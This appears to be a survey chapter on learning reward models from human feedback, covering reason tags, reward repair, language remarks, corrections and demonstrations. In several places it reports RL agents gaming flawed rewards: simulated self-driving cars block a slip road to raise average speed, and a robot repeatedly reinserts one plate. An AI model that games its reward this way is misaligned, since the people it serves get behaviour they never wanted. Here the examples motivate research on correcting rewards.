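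In an earlier, less demanding method, Basu, Singhal and Dragan asked people which feature had driven their choice (*Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, 2018). Ten students answered 20 queries with this extra question and 20 without it. Because only the students knew what they wanted, the researchers showed them the behaviour learned from each set of answers in ten new situations and asked which they preferred. According to *Tell my why* (2024), the extra question can improve learning, but the method works only if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

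### Reason tags

People can give reasons by ticking boxes, which is quicker than writing sentences. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles to a goal. Both clips had the same start, goal and obstacles. The person chose the better clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

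The reward model is a small neural network with two outputs. One predicts the reward at each step, and the other predicts which reasons the teacher ticked for the preferred clip. Both outputs use the same hidden layer, so learning to predict "safe clearance" encourages that layer to represent the distance to obstacles, which the reward output can then use. A third part of the loss, the *regularisation* term, uses no feedback from the teacher and discourages large rewards and sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next.

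People answered all 350 queries before training. Nayak and colleagues then froze the reward model and added its output to the ordinary task reward. The robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of tests with the task reward alone, and in 77.5% with the learned human reward added.

That comparison measures the value of the human feedback as a whole. To see what the reasons contributed, Nayak and colleagues trained the reward model with and without them, and gave the human reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators also compared the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them.

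| Reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.1 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a reward model that otherwise learned only from choices. Regularisation helped more and required no extra work from the teacher. With regularisation in place, adding reasons raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. The tests covered only four obstacle layouts, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On this evidence, a designer should try regularisation before asking people for reasons.

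*Tell my why* instead lets the teacher mark which moments in the two clips mattered for the choice. The software finds the moments that most affect the reward model's predictions by measuring how much a small change at each step would alter them. It then adds a loss when these moments differ from the teacher's. With 700 comparisons from a synthetic teacher and ten runs per task, the marks clearly sped up learning for one of three simulated robots, and final performance was about the same with or without them. The synthetic teacher derived its marks from an agent that had already learned the task, so a person's marks might be less useful. Marking moments would also take more mental effort, as the paper acknowledges.

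### A reason that stands for thousands of examples

A reason can do more if the software uses it to invent examples. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a system called ITERS on this idea. It begins with a reward that somebody has already written, which may be wrong, and corrects it in rounds:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
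2. The software shows the teacher the agent's ten best episodes, as judged by that reward.
3. The teacher marks the start and end of any unwanted stretch and gives a reason.
4. The software generates 10,000 similar stretches for each one the teacher marked.
5. A neural network learns from these to predict the teacher's dissatisfaction, and its prediction changes the reward for the next round.

Showing the teacher the highest-scoring episodes makes sense because a faulty reward causes harm where it is high. The teacher needs to see episodes that score well but look bad.

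The teacher can give one of three kinds of reason: a feature of the situation, such as a car's speed; the actions, such as a series of steering wheel turns; or a rule, such as "more than three changes of speed in this stretch".

The software generates examples that keep whatever the teacher named and randomise the rest. Suppose the table-clearing robot drags a plate across the table, and the teacher marks that stretch and names the plate's height above the surface. The examples keep that height, with a little random noise, but change the position of the arm, the lighting and the other dishes. If the teacher gives a rule instead, the software generates random stretches that satisfy it. The examples may be unrealistic or even impossible, which Gajcin and colleagues list as something to improve.

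The network R_s learns to predict the number of rounds in which the teacher has marked a given stretch. Its training data also includes episodes from an agent fully trained on the original reward, initially labelled 0. A stretch gets a label of 1 when the teacher first marks it. The label increases if a later marked stretch matches it on the features the teacher named, so repeated complaints count for more.

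### The sign of the correction

The paper gives the agent's reward at each step as

R_env + λR_s

where R_env is the original reward, λ sets the strength of the feedback, and R_s looks at the last few steps. As printed, this has the wrong sign. R_s predicts a number of complaints, which should be zero or more, and every value of λ in the experiments is positive, so the formula would pay the agent for its faults. The text describes the term as a penalty that grows with each mark. The formula should therefore be

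R_env − λR_s

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for a plate it dragged to the dishwasher, the teacher has marked dragging in two rounds, and λ is 0.5. The step is then worth 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If the minus sign were a plus, the step would be worth 2, and the robot would drag every plate.

### Three tests with a synthetic teacher

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a deliberately incomplete reward. A program did the marking and supplied the reasons.

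| | Grid world | Highway | Stock control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Drive on a four-lane road without crashing | Buy and sell stock for 14 days |
| Missing from the reward | A penalty for turning on the spot | A penalty for changing lanes | The cost of deliveries |
| What the program marked | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
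| Reason given | The four actions | The car's sideways position | A rule counting the orders |
| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Best λ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average number of marked stretches | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |

In the grid world and stock control, ITERS matched an agent trained on the complete reward. On the highway, it reduced lane changes to that agent's level. The researchers plotted lane changes there because the total rewards hardly differed between agents. Each result is an average of three runs.

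The highway task needed far more marks because, as Gajcin and colleagues explain, a car can change lanes too often in many different ways. The form of the reason probably also raised the number. Naming the car's sideways position preserves the particular lanes it passed through, so marking a car that weaves between lanes one and two teaches the agent little about weaving between lanes three and four. A rule that counted lane changes would have covered every case, as the rule about orders did in stock control.

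The small numbers of marks don't measure all the work a person would do. The program could check every episode instantly, but a teacher who saw ten episodes in each of 50 rounds would watch 500 to make those three marks, unless they were satisfied and stopped early. Somebody also has to choose λ. The researchers tried three or four values per task, and the results depended on the choice. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce the lane changes within 50 rounds.

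In stock control, the penalty depends on a week of orders, but the agent observes only its current stock, so it can't tell whether its next order will be the third or the sixth. It can still learn to order less often, such as by waiting until stock runs low and then buying more, and this was evidently enough. For a rule like "don't fetch the same plate twice", the agent would need to remember which plates it had fetched.

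### Why a penalty can change the best policy

Many researchers add terms to a reward to speed up learning, usually without wanting to change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that an arbitrary term can change it. The bonus for progress that Nie and colleagues used avoids this because its terms cancel over an episode. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that any bounded score for each situation can replace progress, provided that γ is below 1 and the episodes are long enough. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that terms of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from changes to the reward's scale and zero point, no other kind of added term does so in every environment, a result that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates.

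The ITERS penalty doesn't cancel in this way. In the grid world, each move forward subtracts 1 from the reward, turning leaves it unchanged and reaching the goal adds 1. If the goal is four steps straight ahead, walking there gives a total of −3 and spinning on the spot gives 0, so spinning is the best policy. If R_s has risen to 3 for four turns in a row and λ is 0.1, each further turn is penalised by 0.3. Spinning through a 50-step episode then gives a total of about −14, so walking to the goal becomes better.

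The teacher wants this because the original reward favoured the wrong policy, and a term that preserved the best policy under that reward would have preserved the spinning. But the same freedom means that bad feedback can do lasting harm. If the teacher marks a clip of a wobbling wine glass and gives "holding a glass" as the reason, the penalty covers every trip with a glass, and the robot may do best by leaving the glasses on the table. Too strong a penalty can also hinder learning. In the grid world, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 slowed the agent's learning, and Gajcin and colleagues think this was because nearly every action then brought a large penalty.

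### Repairing a reward through comparisons

ITERS needs a teacher who can find a fault and explain it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a flawed reward using only comparisons. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) learns a correction *g* for each step and adds it to the original reward. The correction can be positive or negative, and the comparisons determine its size, so nobody has to set a λ for the penalty.

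In each round, the agent trains on the repaired reward. The teacher then compares the agent's rollouts with those of a *reference policy*, which might be an older controller or a policy trained to imitate a few expert demonstrations. The reference policy can be poor overall as long as it avoids some of the agent's faults, so that the comparison exposes them.

Suppose the original reward is 1 for each plate that enters the dishwasher. The agent puts the same plate in and takes it out ten times, for a return of 10. The reference policy slowly loads four plates, for a return of 4, and the teacher prefers this behaviour. The correction has to close this gap of 6, either by raising the rewards in the reference rollout or by lowering them in the agent's. Either change can satisfy an ordinary preference loss, but raising the reference rollout's rewards is risky because it can also reward the reference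 policy's bad habits, such as its slowness.

PBRR therefore adds two terms to the loss. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the first term penalises any correction to the preferred rollout, so the software tends to lower the other rollout's reward instead. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the second term penalises corrections to either rollout. Both terms assume that flawed rewards are mostly too high in a few places and about right elsewhere. Their weight shrinks over the rounds, so that the teacher's preferences override this assumption if it is wrong.

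Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with rewards known to go wrong. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of cars on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learned to block the slip road so that nobody could join. The other tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. It was already well ahead on three of them after two rounds. When the researchers removed the two extra terms, PBRR performed worse and less stably, and the repaired reward did overvalue the reference policy's poor actions.

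A synthetic teacher gave all the answers, with some random error, and each result averages three runs. The teacher compared whole episodes of between 100 and 5,760 steps, which a person would find slow and difficult. The experiments therefore support repairing a roughly sensible reward over learning a new one, but they measured the number of answers, not the effort a person would need to give them. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests the agent had found a flaw in the reward that the comparisons hadn't corrected.

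### "Move faster"

Both of these methods teach the agent what to avoid. But a teacher often also knows what would be better, and can say so after seeing a single clip. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) learn a reward from remarks such as "move farther from the stove".

The software must first learn what such remarks mean. It trains on pairs of clips, A and B, and each pair has a sentence describing how B differs from A. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ. Training adjusts both so that ψ points in the same direction as the change from φ(A) to φ(B). The sentences only describe differences, so "moves faster" doesn't imply that faster is better.

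When the teacher comments on a clip, the software adds the remark to the clip:

φ(improved) = φ(clip) + ψ(remark)

This describes an imagined, improved clip. The reward model then learns from two kinds of comparison, both using the Bradley–Terry model. The improved clip should score higher than the original, since the teacher asked for the change. It should also score higher than the clips that other remarks would have produced, since the teacher could have asked for any change and chose this one.

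The second kind shows how much different things matter. Suppose φ has just two numbers, for speed and distance from the stove, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The teacher sees a clip at (0.5, 0.2) and says "move farther from the stove", which adds (0, 1). The first comparison, (0.5, 1.2) against (0.5, 0.2), shows that distance has a positive weight. The software then compares the result with "move faster", which would have given (1.5, 0.2). For the teacher's remark to win, distance must have a larger weight than speed. A single remark has revealed both facts, from one clip. (In the real system, the numbers don't have such neat meanings.)

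Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comparisons and 20 typed remarks, and half of them started with the remarks. In a survey, they rated remarks 23.9% higher on average. Answering a query with a remark also took 11.3% less time, including the typing. Nine of the ten found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for remarks).

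A remark requires watching one clip instead of two, but typing it must have used up much of the time saved, and the time per remark varied more than the time per comparison. After every five queries, the software used the learned reward to pick the best of a fixed set of recordings, rather than to train a new policy, and the person rated the chosen recording. Overall, these ratings improved faster with remarks, although they dropped between the fifth and tenth queries. The study shows that people can convey their preferences well through remarks, but not that an agent trained on the resulting reward would behave well.

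To prepare the system for this one task, the researchers collected 321 recordings and 496 sentences, many written by a language model. The system can't handle remarks about objects missing from that data. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) later let the software choose which clip to show next. In another study of ten people, this raised ratings by a further 8.31% over random clips.

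### A correction as a preference

Taking over is sometimes the easiest way to explain. If the table-clearing robot tilts a full glass, a person can stop it and guide the arm the rest of the way with the glass upright. Unlike a demonstration of the whole task, this correction starts from a situation the robot got into. The person may only be rescuing the robot, so it would be a mistake to treat the correction as ideal behaviour.

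Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make the weaker assumption that the corrected movement is better than what the robot was about to do. The robot's plan for the rest of the trip serves as the second clip, so one correction gives a comparison without anyone answering a query. The software can compare the two movements as wholes. It can also stretch or shrink both to 30 points and compare them point by point, which gives 30 comparisons.

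When the person steps in is also informative. If they stopped the robot at six seconds, its behaviour had presumably been getting worse. Wang and Fitzgerald tried two versions of this idea. In one, the behaviour gets worse at every moment until the stop. In the other, it improves up to a peak and then gets worse, and the software has to estimate when the peak occurred. The second seems more realistic, since a robot may carry a glass well for five seconds before tilting it.

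They tested these ideas on 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The first test was to infer from a correction where the person wanted the object to go. Comparing point by point worked much better than comparing whole movements, with an average error score of 0.07 against 0.70. The second test was to predict how soon the person would step in. The simple assumption of steady decline did best, ahead of the version with a peak. Its average error was about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the point-by-point comparisons. Combining the point-by-point comparisons with the assumption of decline did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections the software had never seen.

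These tests show that corrections contain information about what people want, but no robot learned from the results. Wang and Fitzgerald leave that for later work, along with testing whether people would then need to correct the robot less often. The method also requires knowing what the robot would have done next. That is easy if the robot follows a stored plan, but a policy that picks one action at a time has no plan, so the software would have to simulate the policy's next actions.

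### Changing the policy or the skills directly

Corrections can train an agent directly, without first being turned into a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, a person supplies better actions for a few moments in the agent's rollouts. The method then adjusts the agent's estimates of how good each action is, using a loss that pushes the corrected action's estimate above the others by a margin. The agent learns from an imperfect reward as well. In Judah and colleagues' work, critiques of battles also shaped the policy directly.

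Feedback of this kind can take effect at once, whereas a new reward has no effect until the agent has trained on it. But a reward draws on everything the teacher has said. Yang and colleagues used remarks from a synthetic teacher in both ways. When each remark switched the robot to a recording that matched the remark better, its behaviour improved but never reached the best available, because the software kept no record of earlier remarks and could cycle between good recordings. When they used the same kind of remark to train a reward model, all the earlier remarks continued to influence the reward.

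Another way to stop earlier advice from getting lost is to keep a written memory. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system for robots in which a vision-language model breaks a task into steps and writes a short program for each one. MEMO has no reward model. A person who sees a mistake stops the robot and explains it, for instance by saying that the arm should go higher. The software rephrases the comment and files it in a "skillbook" under the action and the objects involved. It also looks for a general lesson, so "you hit the table" might become "keep a safe height above the table". When a step succeeds, the software saves its program as a template with the specific numbers removed.

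Before writing a program for a new step, the model looks up comments and templates about similar actions and objects. Between sessions, a language model merges related comments and discards those that contradict a program that worked. This is needed because when many people give advice on the same task, such as opening doors, some of it will be repeated and some will be wrong.

Twenty people gave 224 comments on 20 simulated tasks, such as making toast and emptying a fridge. MEMO then attempted five new tasks without further help and succeeded 78% of the time. Without the merging step, it succeeded 42% of the time. On "pour the can", merging raised success from 40% to 100%, because the robot looked up irrelevant advice without merging. Two earlier methods, one of which used the same comments, scored 40% and 28%.

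The same skillbook also worked on a real arm, where people could make up to five further comments per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of attempts, with about 1.5 comments per attempt. The earlier method that used the same comments succeeded in 60%, with about 2.8. Merging made less difference here. The version without it succeeded in 84% of attempts, which is only one fewer success in 25 attempts (five at each of five tasks).

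A person can read a skillbook and delete a bad entry, which is much harder with a neural network's reward. But MEMO works only when someone can put the problem into words and a program can act on them. Advice such as "go higher" is easy to turn into code. For a backflip, where advice is not easy to code, a learned reward lets the agent work out the movements by practising.

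## Combining clip feedback with human demonstrations

A learned reward lets an agent work out movements by practising, but the teacher can prefer good behaviour only after it appears in a clip. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents taught only by comparisons made no progress in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Someone who can play the game can get the agent started with a few recordings of their play, and comparisons can then improve on the behaviour it copied.

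### What each source supplies

One recorded demonstration of clearing a table shows an untrained robot how to reach for the plates, grip them and find the dishwasher, steps it might never do in the right order by itself. A demonstration also conveys far more information than a comparison between clips. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

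An agent that only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. People may also not want an agent to behave the way they demonstrate. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Comparing clips helps with both problems, because the teacher can prefer an attempt that they couldn't or wouldn't have demonstrated.

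Demonstrating can also be hard work. In a user study for *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference queries with 12 people from an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving its arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for moving the arm.

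### Imitation first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two sources on nine Atari games. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play. Training then went as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations, which researchers call *behavioural cloning*.
2. The agent plays the game, and software cuts clips of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) from its rollouts.
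3. The teacher compares 500 pairs of these clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
5. The agent practises for 100,000 steps, the teacher compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains again. This step repeats 500 times.

The agent needs step 4 because its learning algorithm estimates future reward, and the demonstrations have no rewards until the reward model supplies them. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout step 5, where one term of the training loss keeps pushing the estimated value of the expert's action above the values of the alternatives, so the agent continues to imitate the expert.

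The software can also make comparisons from the demonstrations. It matches each of the 1,000 agent clips in step 3's 500 pairs with a random demonstration clip and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 *automatic labels* without asking anyone. Some will be wrong, since a random 1.7 seconds of expert play may show nothing useful. But the labels cover only the agent's early clips, so they don't directly penalise it for overtaking the expert later.

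### Results on nine games

In most runs, the teacher was synthetic. Besides the full schedule of 6,800 labels, the researchers tried reduced ones of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. These are the average scores with the full schedule:

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
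| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent trained with demonstrations and 1,133 labels beat one trained with 6,800 labels alone. A fifth of the demonstration data, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of it.

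In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference. They hurt performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest. The Enduro expert played poorly enough that every trained agent did better, so continued imitation held the agents back. When the researchers phased out the imitation term, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Adding comparisons to imitation also usually helped. The combined method beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and in six of them it did so with every labelling schedule. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons made the agent much worse. Rewards are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, and the synthetic teacher labels these pairs as ties. This leaves the reward model little to learn from, and training on it probably drew the agent away from the good behaviour it had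 copied.

Automatic labels solved this problem by giving the reward model many examples of successful play to compare with the agent's failures. The resulting agent even beat one trained on Private Eye's real score. Automatic labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout they made performance worse, because the demonstrator never used the game's best trick of tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it.

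Ibarz and colleagues report that their agents surpassed human performance in Pong and Enduro. The demonstrator was weak at both games and lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. The Breakout agent also scored higher on average than its demonstrator, although its scores varied widely between runs. In the other six games, the agents scored well below the demonstrator. Comparisons can therefore help an agent outperform the person it copied, but these experiments offer little evidence that they can help it outperform a good player.

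The researchers also tested human contractors as teachers, using demonstrations but no automatic labels. The contractors' labels led to better performance than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and led to clearly worse performance in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The contractors also got between 5% and 10% of their labels wrong. When the researchers added mistakes to the synthetic labels at similar rates, performance barely fell in most games, but it fell noticeably in Montezuma's Revenge.

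### Whether demonstrations halve the teacher's time

According to Ibarz and colleagues, demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They count one hour for every 750 labels, plus the time spent playing the demonstrations. On that basis, 6,800 labels take about 9.1 hours, while 3,400 labels and a full set of demonstrations take 4.7 to 5.9 hours.

To compare games, they rescaled each score so that random play is 0 and the best result from any method is 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 answers, the lowest score across the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 answers alone.

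Adding demonstrations saves human time in these games, but the saving is uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, no number of comparisons tested could replace the demonstrations, whereas Pong needed very few synthetic labels with or without them, so recording demonstrations only added work. The hours are also mostly hypothetical, because a program judged the clips. They leave out the time the expert spent learning to play and any failed recordings. Unlike OPRIDE, which learned from low-quality unlabelled recordings, this method relied on a person already good at most of the games.

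The method could also be fragile. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen, and at one point they did this slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Ranking demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour

LEOPARD, the method introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), extends the use of automatic labels. It ranks successful demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour, including later behaviour, and failed demonstrations below all of it. The teacher can also rank the demonstrations against each other.

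The software treats a ranking as a series of choices. If R is the predicted return of a demonstration and R₁, R₂, … are those of the agent's rollouts, the probability of choosing the demonstration is

exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …)

With a single rollout, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the predicted return is 3 for a demonstration of table clearing, and 1 and 0 for two of the robot's rollouts. The probability is about 0.84, which gives a loss of 0.17. If the robot improves and its rollouts' predicted returns rise to 3 and 2, the probability falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.86. Training therefore pushes the rollouts' predicted returns back down.

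This pressure makes sense while the demonstrator is better than the agent. But with the weak Enduro player, it would penalise the agent for driving well, unless the teacher's comparisons outweighed it. Brown and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and a program answered the queries. With limited feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed the usual approach of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. Mixing several kinds of feedback often worked better than using the same amount of one kind.

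### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Bıyık and colleagues combine the sources without treating a demonstration as better than anything else. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, and that only the weights are unknown. The software keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible set of weights *w*. Demonstrations set the initial belief:

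b₀(*w*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × R(*w*))

Here P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before any feedback, R(*w*) is the total return of the demonstrations under those weights, and β sets how much to trust the demonstrator. After each query, the software multiplies the current probability of each *w* by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

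Suppose a person demonstrates carrying a glass across the kitchen, and the software starts with three possible rewards, all equally likely. With β = 1, the demonstration makes the first reward less likely. The person then compares a fast, wobbly clip with a slow, steady one and chooses the steady one.

| What matters | Return of the demonstration | Belief after the demonstration | Probability of choosing the steady clip | Belief after the answer |
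|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Mostly steadiness | 1 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The demonstration fit the last two rewards equally well, but the answer to the query could distinguish them. It also helped that the software could choose a query for that purpose.

In simulations with a synthetic teacher, one demonstration and 10 queries recovered the weights about as well as 20 to 35 queries alone, depending on the task. But on a simulated robot arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with the arm. Poor demonstrations can lead the software to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which later answers then have to correct.

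Fifteen people tested DemPref on a real robot arm that had to reach a goal, avoid a block and stay low. Each person taught the arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. They controlled the arm from a keyboard, which many found difficult. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and showed people the results on the real robot, with the block and goal in new places.

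People rated the robot trained with queries as significantly better at the task, and more of them wanted to use that method again. Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal. They had learned to avoid the block too strongly, and it was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. But people didn't find DemPref significantly easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each query. Replacing four demonstrations with 15 queries improved the result, but the study didn't give the two methods equal amounts of human time.

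### What theory says about regret

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much demonstrations can reduce the score an agent loses while learning. In each round of their algorithm, BRIDGE, the agent tries two policies and the teacher compares the results. The *regret* of a round is the gap between the best policy's expected score and the average for the two policies tried. The total regret over all rounds measures the score lost during learning, including losses from mistakes such as a robot breaking plates.

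BRIDGE first clones the demonstrator. It then draws a boundary around the cloned policy and considers only policies that would produce similar behaviour. The boundary's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. Within the boundary, the algorithm picks pairs of policies whose comparison would be most informative. Over *T* rounds, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most

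√*T* × √log(1 + *T*/*n*) + √*T* / √(*n*γ)

In this formula, γ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the expert's behaviour, not the discount factor. If the expert occasionally has to do something unusual, such as catch a falling glass, γ is small and the agent needs more demonstrations to learn that action.

For 100 rounds, the first term is about 15.5 with 10 demonstrations, 8.3 with 100 and 3.1 with 1,000. With unlimited demonstrations, the regret falls to zero, because the proof assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, so perfect imitation would leave nothing to learn. The theorem therefore supports using demonstrations to save queries and avoid dangerous exploration, but it doesn't show how much comparisons will help an agent outperform an imperfect demonstrator.

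Macuglia and colleagues tested what happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes. In a small grid world, 1,000 perfect demonstrations left only 8% of the candidate policies. When 10% of the demonstrated actions were random, 66% of the candidates remained, and with 20% random actions, 95% did. Drawing the boundary around the candidates too tightly was also harmful, because it could exclude the best policy.

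With a synthetic teacher, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone on four simulated tasks. On the two harder tasks, however, the algorithms only had to choose from policies that the researchers had made by adding noise to the cloned one, which is much easier than learning a new skill.

### When imitation first doesn't help

Cloning helps an agent that practises because it leads the agent to better situations. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings doesn't explore, so it loses this benefit. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with one demonstration and 200 synthetic comparisons per task. Average success was 42.5% with comparisons alone and 41.5% when the policy first imitated the demonstration.

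Gao and colleagues instead use the demonstration to work out which moments in a clip matter. For each moment *t*, the software finds the most similar moment in the demonstration and measures the distance *d* between them. The weight of that moment in the clip's return is

w(*t*) = exp(−*d*(*t*)/τ) / Σ exp(−*d*(*k*)/τ)

where the sum covers every moment *k* in the clip. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. With τ = 0.7, which worked best in their tests, moments at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. The reward model then compares weighted sums of rewards instead of plain ones.

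This raised average success to 68.7%. One possible weakness is that a bad mistake may look nothing like the demonstration. If the table-clearing robot carries a glass perfectly and then throws it, the throw could get very little weight, even though it is why the teacher rejected the clip.

A trained agent provided the demonstrations in these tests. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences still uses a reward function in place of people, because of the cost. However, Gao and colleagues also collected 200 comparisons from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks. Their method succeeded 56.4% of the time on the first task and 70.0% on the second, compared with 2.0% and 40.4% for a method that ranks demonstrations above other recordings.

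### Rating how closely the agent matches a video

All of these methods need demonstrations that the software can relate to the agent's own observations, and usually to its actions. An ordinary video of a person doesn't provide that link, because a person's body differs from the robot's. In *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) had people make the link. The teacher saw a 0.3-second clip from an example video beside a clip from the same point in the agent's attempt, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and the agent used the predictions as its reward.

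A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 200 ratings of random movements and 150 ratings collected as it trained. It did two backflips in eight seconds, while a robot taught with 350 pairwise comparisons did one. On a hand-written backflip reward, the robot taught with ratings scored 3,365 and the one taught with comparisons scored 2,064. An agent trained directly on that reward scored 19,860.

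The comparison gives the video method an advantage, since the example video showed the agent with the highest backflip reward. The teachers of the other robot had no such example, and 350 comparisons is far fewer than the 900 that Christiano and colleagues used for their backflip. The researchers then used a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, and the robot learned a recognisable version from 365 ratings. This use of the method is more practical, because the teacher doesn't need to know how to do a backflip or control the robot. The reward still depends on resemblance to the video, though, so the agent isn't rewarded for improving on it.

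### Demonstrating after watching the agent

People can also adapt their demonstrations to what the agent has learned. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions, because it can then choose better questions. Their proof assumes that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but a 2010 experiment suggests that this isn't always true.

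In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, Zang, Tian and colleagues asked twenty people to teach an agent a small version of Pac-Man. Ten played 30 games for the agent to learn from and never saw the result. The other ten played 15 games, let the agent practise, and then watched it play. When it made a mistake, they could rewind the game and show it what to do from that point, up to 15 times.

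The people who watched gave fewer demonstrations, 24 on average, but their agents scored significantly higher by the end. Those whose agents had started badly changed their own play the most. The people who watched also had a better idea of what they had taught. All ten could estimate how well their agent played, and all ten felt they had made a difference, compared with five of the others in each case. Because the agents also learned from the game's own points, the study is evidence about the value of well-aimed demonstrations but not about learning a reward.

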